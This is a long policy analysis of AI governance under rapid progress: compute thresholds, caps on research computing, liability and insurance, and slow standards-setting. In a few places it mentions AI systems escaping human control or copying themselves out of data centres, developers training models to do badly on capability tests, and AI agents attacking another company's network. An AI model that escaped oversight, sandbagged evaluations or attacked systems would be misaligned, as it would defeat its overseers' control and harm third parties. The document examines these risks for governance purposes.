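As software improves, developers need less computing to build a model of a given ability. This weakens any law that regulates models based on the amount of computing used to build them, because a developer can stay below the limit and still build a model as capable as the regulated ones. Rules about how a company divides up its data centres hold up better, since they apply to all its computing, regardless of how much each chip can do.

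### What the laws count

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a typical language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens in the training data. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

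The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 operations. California's law applies to models above 10^26, and puts its heaviest duties on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's law uses the same two figures and takes effect in January 2027. Llama 3.1 is well above the European threshold but below the American ones.

A developer can work out a model's training compute from its plans, but nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* adds that large projects are hard to hide because they often need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

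### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, developers can match a model trained at the threshold with a ninth of the computing. If the pace doubles, they get four years' worth of improvement in those two years and need only an eighty-first.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Computing needed after two years | After two years at twice the pace |
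|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 3 times | 1/9 | 1/81 |
| 10 times | 1/100 | 1/10,000 |
| 50 times | 1/2,500 | 1/6,250,000 |

The cost of computing shows who could stay under the threshold. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent and does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, then 10^25 operations cost about $14 million. A ninth as many operations would cost $1.5 million, and a hundredth as many would cost $140,000, which a university department could afford.

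For some years, the standard estimate was that algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* now puts the improvement at about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Negotiators settled on the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023. At tenfold a year, a model that needed that much computing then would need only about 10^22 operations now, a tenth of the amount the Commission uses as a rough guide to whether a model is general-purpose.

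Estimates of how fast algorithms improve are very uncertain because few companies publish their training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that matched earlier ones despite being trained with less computing and found yearly improvements from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10. It calls this method "quite unreliable".

Small developers may also benefit less from better algorithms than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern language models with an older design at different sizes. The modern design was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. If improvements mostly help large runs, many of them will hardly help a developer trying to match a threshold model with a hundredth of the computing. The threshold would then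 become outdated more slowly than the table implies. However, the experiments were tiny, and the paper extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude to reach the size of recent models.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the improvement in algorithms between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grew as developers built larger models. If growth in computing brought most of the gains, automated researchers might not speed them up much, and a takeoff might not make thresholds go out of date much faster. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this dependence on scale matters less than it seems, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. The size of their training runs changes little in that time, so most of what they measure should be real improvement in the algorithms.

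As algorithms improve, a fixed computing threshold first stops covering developers behind the leaders. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown explain that better efficiency lets more developers reach a given level of performance and lets those with the most computing reach a higher one. Leading developers have generally used better algorithms to build stronger models, and have used more computing as well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and probably passed 10^26 operations.

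In a fast takeoff at one leading company, computing thresholds would probably still cover the company that mattered most. They would work less well in a slow takeoff, when dozens of smaller developers would have time to reach the same abilities with far less computing.

### What the count leaves out

Developers can greatly improve a model after its main training, for example by teaching it to reason step by step or to use tools. Estimates collected by Epoch AI suggest that one such technique often improves a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 30 times. A model trained with 10^25 operations could then perform like one trained with up to 3 × 10^26. California counts later training towards its threshold, but this makes little difference if the technique needs little computing.

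Training thresholds don't count the computing a model uses to think for longer or the number of copies a company runs. A threshold would apply equally to a company with one automated researcher and a company with a million if their models were identical, even though only the second could cause a takeoff.

A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and needed 3 percent of the computing. The computing counted for the small model usually leaves out what was used to train the large one. This matters most for companies with little hardware. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025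 tried to address distillation by also covering models distilled from a regulated model if their computing cost more than $5 million.

### Thresholds as a first filter

All this would be a strong objection if the amount of computing alone decided what a developer had to do. Defenders of thresholds see them as an easy first filter that spares thousands of small developers from paperwork and helps officials decide where to look more closely. The EU's AI Act works roughly this way. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not dangerous, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold to the list based on its test results or number of users.

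The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, but the European Parliament and the member states then have at least three months to object. If efficiency had been tripling each year and progress became ten times faster, the computing needed for a given ability would fall about sixteenfold in three months, before the new threshold took effect. California's process is slower because a state agency can only recommend changes to the legislature.

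A threshold based on ability would track the danger more closely than one based on computing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes identifying which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and redirecting resources away from that research once a company crosses a threshold. Such a rule would impose little burden if the danger never came. But officials would need reliable tests of unreleased models, and a developer could train its model to do badly on those tests.

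Revenue is easy to check, which makes it a good way to exempt small businesses. It is a poor guide to an internal takeoff, since a company with rich investors could make a lot of progress without selling anything. A threshold based on research spending would cover that company. It would also include the cost of running automated researchers, which training thresholds leave out, but accountants would have to decide which costs count as research.

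### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep a computing threshold up to date. From 1996 it required an export licence for high-performance computers above a speed limit, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia.

By the end of the 1990s, a manufacturer could exceed the limit of 2,000 MTOPS by putting a few ordinary processors in one machine. The government announced a limit of 6,500 in July 1999 and raised it three more times in the next eighteen months, to 85,000. In January 2002 it announced a limit of 190,000, 95 times the limit of six years earlier. Congress had made increases harder in 1997 by requiring 180 days' notice before each one for the countries under this limit, though it later cut the wait to 60 days.

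Frequent updates didn't make the controls work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that the system was ineffective. Buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster more powerful than any single machine they could import without a licence. In 2002 the auditors also criticised the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, because the government had not properly analysed its effect on national security. The government replaced MTOPS with a different measure in 2006.

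Officials in the 1990s at least knew whether to raise or lower their threshold. An AI threshold has to fall by a factor of nine every two years, on the old estimate, to keep covering the same abilities as algorithms improve. But it has to rise about fivefold a year to keep covering only the few largest developers, so a single threshold can't do both. The 1990s officials could also look up a new processor's speed in its maker's catalogue, whereas AI developers keep their best algorithms secret.

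### Controls on running data centres

A government can regulate what happens inside data centres without setting a threshold for the number of computing operations. Chan and colleagues want officials, AI companies and data centre operators to agree in advance on procedures for pausing particular research jobs. They also propose running some tests of automated researchers on networks with no outside connection, so that a system could not copy itself elsewhere or send out its results.

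An operator can stop a computing job in minutes, so a pause could work at any takeoff speed if the legal powers already existed. Finding the right job is harder, because the same chips can train a new model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. An official who can't tell the two apart has to stop all the jobs or let them all run.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development depends on inspectors being able to check that the computing they can see is doing what the company claims, and that the company has no other computing they can't see. Lifland also warns against rules that only delay large training runs, because researchers would keep finding better methods in the meantime. The company could use those methods all at once when it got permission to train,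 or a rival could steal them.

### The proposal to cap research computing

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published a detailed plan for limits of this kind. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies first report how they use their computing, and then move most of it away from research that makes AI more capable.

Each company would log every job on its chips, recording the user, the type of chip, the hours, and the model or data involved. Staff and AI systems would sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. Anything that helps with both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities research, and customer conversations that the company later trains on would too. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and add them up.

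A longer version (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests publishing the results every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify each report, which would include an estimate of its error and descriptions of perhaps thirty randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as harmless. In the plan's example, a company cuts the share of its computing used for capabilities from about 66 percent to 20 percent and raises the share used for serving customers from 19 percent to 51 percent, so its chips still earn money.

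Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this probably isn't enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, and want governments to use the year to arrange something more lasting. They published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. The urgency comes partly from METR's findings at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took those findings as a reason to expect AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff.

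An earlier version shows that a crude limit might need little set-up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests that companies use at least 70 percent of their computing to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results they publish. Inspectors wouldn't need to judge whether the research is really about safety, because a company that used this share to improve its products would have to give the improvements to its competitors. In an emergency, the government could require companies to use all their computing to serve customers, which would stop them training new models.

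### Does a cap still work when each chip does more?

A cap on the share of computing used for research keeps its force as algorithms improve, because better algorithms raise what each chip can do with or without the cap. A company that has cut research from 66 to 15 percent of its computing still has 4.4 times less computing for research than it would without the cap. How much this slows progress depends on whether people or AI do the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as varying with research computing to the power of 0.45. At that exponent, the cap would roughly halve the pace if people still did all the thinking. Once AI does the thinking, the cap reduces the number of researchers as well as their experiments, and progress could slow by nearly the full factor of 4.4.

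The cap weakens mainly because companies keep buying chips. If a company's total computing grows 2.5-fold a year, as fast as the world's chip sales, then after about 19 months 15 percent of it will equal the original 66 percent. The company's capacity to run AI agents recovers sooner, because newer chips are especially good at running them. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster than its raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. At the rate Li estimates, the company could run as many research agents as before the cap within a year.

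Suppose AI does all the research, progress is proportional to research computing, and total computing grows 2.5-fold a year. These figures then roughly imply that a takeoff that would have lasted six months would last about 17 months, and one that would have lasted five years would last about 6.6 years. The cap would add at most about 19 months, however long the takeoff. It could turn a fast takeoff into a moderate one, which might give slower levers time to work, but it would make much less difference to a slow one. The delays would be shorter if many of the AI researchers lost to the cap would only have duplicated one another's work.

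Progress probably depends on computing to some extent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combined a model of this link with OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply slower growth in computing. In the resulting forecast, the slowdown delays the arrival of AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time by four years, from 2029 to 2033. METR attributes 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share is less than half, because Anthropic probably also increased its research computing as AI made its staff more productive. If so, limits on research computing would be more effective than METR's figure implies.

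A constant cap also adds most of its time early in takeoff, when it is less valuable, as the AI Futures Project concedes. If an early stage would take a year at full speed and a late one a month, slowing both fourfold adds three years to the first and only three months to the second. Extra time would be most valuable in the late stage, because the systems are more dangerous and could help more with safety research. A cap that tightened as AI improved would correct this, but someone would have to measure the improvement and change the cap within weeks. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) proposes combining the cap, which works at once, with waiting periods before companies use new models for research.

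Cutting capabilities research may not be necessary. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who can redirect computing to safety research from customers, from capabilities research, or from both. Taking it from customers early on reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in one case and from 25 to 14 percent in another. The best rule that also cut capabilities research did less than one percentage point better. But Gan's regulator is not allowed to delay any new capability beyond a deadline, which limits how much slowing research can help. The result also depends on safety research turning computing into protection about as well as Gan assumes.

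Cheating is the most practical problem. A company could label capabilities research as safety work, or have another firm do it on computers outside the audit. Dean and Larsen believe that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors. If that means 6 percent of all computing, a company with a 15 percent cap could be using 21 percent for research, two-fifths more than allowed. Dean and Larsen would start by adding the reports to the safety frameworks that California already requires, but the state can fine a company at most $1 million per violation. They therefore want to move the reports into companies' financial disclosures as soon as possible, where executives who mislead investors have more to lose.

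## Can liability deter harm that arrives before the courts can act?

Investors who lose money because a company misled them can sue it, and people injured by its products can sue under tort law, the rules on when one party must compensate another for harm. Tort law is much older than AI, so it needs almost no set-up time. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, praised tort law as flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

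Liability affects a developer's choices through the payment the developer expects to make, which is the chance of harm, times the chance that a court holds the developer responsible, times the sum it then pays. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and the victims would have a 30 percent chance of recovering the full amount in court. The expected payment is $6 million, so a $10 million safety test that would remove the risk costs the developer more than it saves. If that 30 percent chance were 90 percent, the expected payment would be $18 million, and the test would save more than it costs.

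The choice between negligence and strict liability mostly affects victims' chance of winning. Under negligence, victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of a person who blasts dynamite and a neighbour who keeps a tiger. Both must pay for the injuries they cause, even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil wants courts to treat the development of advanced AI the same way.

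Negligence becomes harder to prove as progress speeds up. Courts judge reasonable care partly by what others in the industry do, and sometimes by published technical standards. If a model is three months old and nobody yet knows how to make it safe, its victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Courts in negligence cases also rarely consider whether the developer should have built the system at all. Under strict liability, a developer pays even for harm that no known precaution would have prevented, so it has a reason to wait until it knows more.

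### Fear of a later judgment

Liability can deter a developer even if no court rules until after a takeoff ends. The developer may leave a risky system switched off because it expects to lose a lawsuit five years later. The delay weakens the threat only moderately. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a payment due in five years is worth 62 percent of the same payment today.

Whether the developer expects to pay at all matters more. For that to happen, courts must still be working after the takeoff, the developer must still own assets they can seize, and the government must be able to enforce their judgments. In a slow takeoff, a company has little reason to doubt any of this. In a fast one, it might expect to control systems so important that no government would dare bankrupt it. If the systems escape human control, there may be no courts left. A developer that thinks a judgment has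 an even chance of being enforced will halve the payment it expects to make.

A fast takeoff could also make the winner much richer. A company worth $1 trillion today might be worth ten times as much afterwards, and could then pay for damage that would bankrupt it now. This would strengthen liability for moderately large harms if the courts kept their authority over the company.

Unlike market access rules, liability doesn't depend on a sale. If a developer's internal system breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital can sue even if it has never bought anything from the developer. State governments suing OpenAI have cited its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa's suit includes a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). But OpenAI had admitted to that attack, and the victims of a more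 secretive developer might never learn whom to sue.

### What small harms can teach

In a slow takeoff, courts, insurers and developers can learn from early accidents. Lawsuits over chatbots are the best current example. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her teenage son. A federal judge let her product liability claim proceed in May 2025, which UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites as a sign that courts are starting to treat AI systems as products. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

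The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life after consulting ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. About five weeks later, long before any court had ruled, the company introduced parental controls. Bad publicity and attention from regulators may have influenced it as much as the lawsuit did. In September 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a California chatbot law named after Adam could set a national standard.

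State governments have since sued OpenAI too. Florida filed suit in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Texas sued the company and Sam Altman on 23 October (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Texas’s lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI’s misleading safety claims*). The campaign group Tech Justice Law and its partners have filed about sixteen cases for private individuals, many of which are now part of a single coordinated proceeding in California.

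All the state suits were filed within about the past six months. In a similar dispute, dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023 over harm to young users of its social networks, and the company settled with states in August 2026. If the suits filed in October 2026 take as long, they will end in the summer of 2029. A fast takeoff that began today would be over by then, and so would one that took two years.

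The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. If the states won on these points, developers would learn to be more careful with chatbots and advertising, but they would learn much less about the risks of automating AI research.

Even a long takeoff may produce few rulings. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the great majority of tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they set almost no precedent. A settlement costs the company money, but other developers may not learn what the company did wrong. Lawsuits can also discourage caution, as when chatbot subscribers brought an antitrust case over AI leaders' public support for a slowdown.

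Insurance could spread the lessons more quickly. An insurer can charge a careless developer more, require particular safety measures, or refuse coverage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) found that insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but have also underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information. Trout expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because customers put little pressure on the company to prevent them.

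Current insurance policies offer little cover for such catastrophes. They almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI. Trout therefore proposes a law that would lead the few largest developers to form a specialised insurer, preferably one they own together. Each would then have a reason to check that the others were careful. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which may have an interest in compulsory cover.

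Insurers also need time to adjust their prices. In a slow takeoff, they can do this every year as claims come in. In a fast takeoff, a one-year policy could be sold when AI systems are assisting researchers and still be in force after AI has replaced those researchers. The premium would reflect the risks of much weaker systems than the ones the policy covered by the end of its term.

### When the damage exceeds the company's value

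Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out that such a company will disregard any liability beyond its assets, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem among start-ups that sell AI legal services. The last term in the formula is therefore the smaller of the damages and the company's assets.

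Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion plans to run a system with a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm to society is $100 billion. If a court is as likely as not to hold the developer liable, a developer that could pay in full would expect to pay $50 billion. This developer can lose only $1 trillion, so it expects to pay $5 billion.

Suppose the developer could halve the risk by spending $20 billion on safeguards. This would reduce the expected harm to society by $50 billion. A company that could pay in full would save $25 billion in expected damages, but this developer would save only $2.5 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't give it enough reason to spend the money. The threat would be no greater if the possible harm rose from $10 trillion to $100 trillion.

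A race weakens deterrence further. If winning is worth $1 trillion to the developer, and the delay from installing the safeguards would reduce its chance of winning by five percentage points, the safeguards have an additional expected cost of $50 billion. Even a company that could pay for the entire disaster would then do better to skip them. In a slow takeoff, the same delay would usually reduce the developer's chance of winning by less, because it would have time to catch up.

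Trout examined whether the main developers could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Anthropic and smaller start-ups probably couldn't, and OpenAI's position was uncertain. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have grown enormously since then, so a claim that large would threaten them less. Trout concludes, to his own surprise, that the race for market share and founders' overconfidence distort developers' decisions more than their inability to pay does. But he based this conclusion on a $20 billion claim, and the worst accidents in a takeoff could easily cost hundreds of times as much.

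Asbestos claims bankrupted Johns-Manville, the largest American maker of asbestos products. When it filed in August 1982, it faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected the total cost to reach at least $2 billion, nearly twice its net worth. A trust for the victims began work in 1988 but soon ran short of money, and since 1995 it has generally paid a tenth or less of the value of each claim. Many of the managers who sold asbestos in the 1940s had little reason to fear the bankruptcy, because asbestos diseases usually take decades to appear and these managers had retired or died by the time the lawsuits came. An AI executive who expects to be rich before the first judgment might feel equally safe, although in a fast takeoff the wait could be years instead of decades.

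### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. When a system causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for, he wants courts to add punitive damages based on the uninsurable risk the developer took.

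Suppose a developer worth $500 billion releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than $500 billion, so even if it were sure to lose in court, it would expect to pay only $50 million. Suppose the model also has a 5 percent chance of causing a related accident that costs $50 million. If a court would award an extra $19 billion in punitive damages for that smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay another $950 million, which makes up the difference.

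Weil's proposal depends on smaller accidents being fairly common. If the related accident had only a 0.1 percent chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be $950 billion, nearly twice what the developer is worth. The proposal therefore works best in a slow takeoff, in which dangerous systems would probably cause many minor accidents first. A fast takeoff might produce a catastrophe with no earlier case in which a court could award the damages.

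Weil would also require developers to hold insurance, in amounts that rise with the dangerous abilities of their models, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by him in February. This part of the plan suits a fast takeoff better because the developer must pay the premium before running the system. If no insurer would cover a model, the developer couldn't legally run it. But an insurer has the same reason as a developer to ignore outcomes in which no court survives to make it pay, so its premium would leave out some of the worst risks.

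*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, an earlier paper by Trout (2024), makes several objections to Weil's proposed use of punitive damages. It argues that this use would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The US Supreme Court has ruled that punitive damages can rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the harm itself, and in the example above they are 380 times as large. Courts might also struggle to find small harms that reliably accompany catastrophic risks. A developer would have to guess how a future jury would estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, so the threat of damages would be hard to plan around.

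Trout would prefer the government to act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to risk. Officials would have to estimate the same tiny probabilities, but they would do so in advance, and developers would know the price. The government couldn't pay for human extinction any more than a company could, so for that risk the premium would work as a tax on dangerous activity, not as insurance.

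Developers might also respond to Weil's scheme by preventing small, embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Regulators would then lose the warnings those accidents provide. Weil accepts that this could happen in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his own summary of the idea, but replies that the size of the punitive damages should depend heavily on whether measures that prevent the small harm also reduce the catastrophic risk. That would help if courts could tell which measures do both, but most of the evidence they would need about how the developer's systems work is inside the company.

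Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue that tort law should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because he thinks liability deals most directly with the central policy problem. Regulators would have time to take over from the courts in a slow takeoff, but they might never do so in a fast one. Liability would then remain one of the main constraints on developers, whether or not it was well suited to that role.

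### The law in late 2026

Legislators have been reluctant to make AI developers pay more for harm. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have raised victims' chances of winning lawsuits by letting courts demand evidence from AI providers and, in some cases, presume that an AI system had caused the harm. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* reports that the Commission withdrew it in October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree. By then the proposal had gone three years without becoming law, which is longer than many possible takeoffs would last.

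The EU did adopt a companion law, the revised Product Liability Directive, in October 2024. It makes producers strictly liable for defective products, explicitly including software, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Like the AI Act's rules on models, it will have little effect on a system that a developer never sells.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's law lost its liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. These laws could still help victims in court, since a developer's own reports may show that it knew about a danger.

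*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) describes an Illinois bill that would protect a developer from liability for catastrophic harm if it had published its safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic backed a rival bill on safety plans, incident reports and liability for harm to children. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the OpenAI-backed bill was unlikely to pass.

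Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The RISE Act of 2025 would instead give developers some immunity for errors that occur when professionals use their products. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have also introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. It would make developers liable for reckless design, which is usually harder to prove than negligence. Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead.

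In October Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have discussed a legal duty of care for AI companies, but their draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If the draft also blocked state lawsuits, it could weaken a lever that already works. Democrats plan to introduce bills on testing and liability after they take control of Congress in January (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).

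The strictest detailed proposal is *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. It outlines a model law that would make developers strictly liable if their AI killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, caused $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The law would cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that would become less useful every year as algorithms improved. The outline doesn't mention compulsory insurance, so a developer could still owe far more in damages than it could pay.

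### Napster and its successors

The music industry's fight against file sharing shows how developers can avoid liability by changing a product's design. Napster, a program that let people copy songs from one another's computers, appeared in June 1999, and record companies sued that December. Napster kept the index of available songs on its own servers, so a court could stop the service by giving orders to one company. After a series of rulings, Napster shut down its network in July 2001, 19 months after the suit began.

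By then its users had alternatives. Gnutella, released in March 2000, had no central index, and services such as Kazaa and Grokster followed in 2001. Entertainment companies sued Grokster that October. Grokster argued that it couldn't control what people did with its software, and two courts agreed. In June 2005 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a company could be liable if it encouraged people to use its product to break copyright law. Grokster closed in November, but other programs, such as BitTorrent, had already spread around the world.

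The threat of lawsuits encouraged developers to build file-sharing services without a central index. These services could spread just as much music, but their developers had a better chance of escaping liability. Record companies also sued about 35,000 users between 2003 and 2008. Most of those who settled paid a few thousand dollars, and file sharing continued.

An AI developer could try something similar by publishing its model's weights and arguing that it has no control over what users do with them. The Future of Life Institute's proposal would counter this by making the developer liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. A takeoff that depends on huge data centres would be much harder to disperse than a file-sharing network. Courts could easily find the company behind it, but they would still have to rule while the company was willing to obey them.

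## Can technical standards be written before they are out of date?

The AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy. An inspector can't check this without knowing what level is appropriate and how to measure it. A technical standard can help by specifying how many past applications a company should test its system on, how to compare errors for men and women, and which records to keep.

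Standards are voluntary under the rules of the European Union (2024), but a company gains a "presumption of conformity" if it meets a standard that the European Commission has requested and later approved. Officials must then assume that the company complies with the matching part of the law unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A company can use another method, but it has to show that the method is good enough. Most companies prefer the standard, so the people who write it largely decide what the law means in practice.

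### From request to publication

Work at ISO, the main international standards body, begins with a three-month vote in which national standards bodies decide whether a proposal is worth pursuing. At least five of them must actively support it and nominate experts. A committee then follows a schedule of 18, 24 or 36 months.

On ISO's 36-month schedule, experts have nearly two years to write a draft. Roughly the last year goes to translation, a vote by national bodies, revisions in response to their comments, and publication. The 24-month schedule halves the drafting time but leaves that last year almost unchanged. Even if an AI system wrote a perfect draft overnight, a fast takeoff could end before ISO published it.

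Standards that support EU law take longer. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write most of them. CEN and CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) gives an average of 6.1 years from the European Commission's request to its approval, in reply to critics who had put it at eight. In an evaluation, the Commission found that drafting and reaching consensus take about three of those years, and called the process much too slow. Another 1.2 years used to pass between publication and approval. CEN and CENELEC have since stopped submitting standards in quarterly batches, and the Commission has cut its part from 0.9 to 0.7 years.

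In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to set a standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) describes clearer deadlines, wider use of specifications from other organisations, and "common specifications" for when a standard isn't ready. Four years would still be longer than any fast takeoff and most moderate ones.

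### The AI Act's late standards

The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the final text of the Act. The standards committee therefore spent its first year drafting standards for a law that legislators were still changing. The standards had to cover ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, missed their April 2025 deadline for standards to support the EU's AI Act, then missed an extended deadline in August, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. Smith, in *What happened*, attributes the delay partly to the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Some of the Act's requirements were also new. Earlier international AI standards mostly helped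 an organisation manage risks to its own goals, whereas the Act protects other people's health, safety and rights.

As the delays grew, a spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the Commission might offer companies temporary guidance instead. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to have a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. In October 2026, 41 months after the request, they published the first, on quality management, but the others were still unfinished.

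The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, when companies would have had no standards to follow. This was one reason the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The lack of standards helped delay these legal duties even though the Act doesn't require companies to follow the standards.

The new timetable is tight too. The European Commission reviews each published standard before approving it. If the review takes 0.7 years, CEN and CENELEC have to publish a standard by about March 2027 for it to be approved before the December duties begin. Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only given itself more time and has left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

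None of these standards covers the general-purpose models that could drive a takeoff, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one that does. If it requested one today, the standard would be approved in early 2033 if it took the average time, or at the end of 2030 if the Commission met its four-year target.

### A faster code for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models can follow a code of practice instead. The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting, and about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners took part. Work began at the end of September 2024, and the experts published the final text just over nine months later, on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

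The code was quicker because a small group of experts controlled the text. They had to listen to the other participants but didn't need their agreement, and no national bodies had to translate the draft or vote on it.

The code carries less legal weight than an approved standard. Signing is voluntary, and although developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity. This may matter little in practice, because the Commission both endorsed the code and enforces the duties it covers, so it would have trouble justifying a fine for a developer that followed the code. Developers that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance another way.

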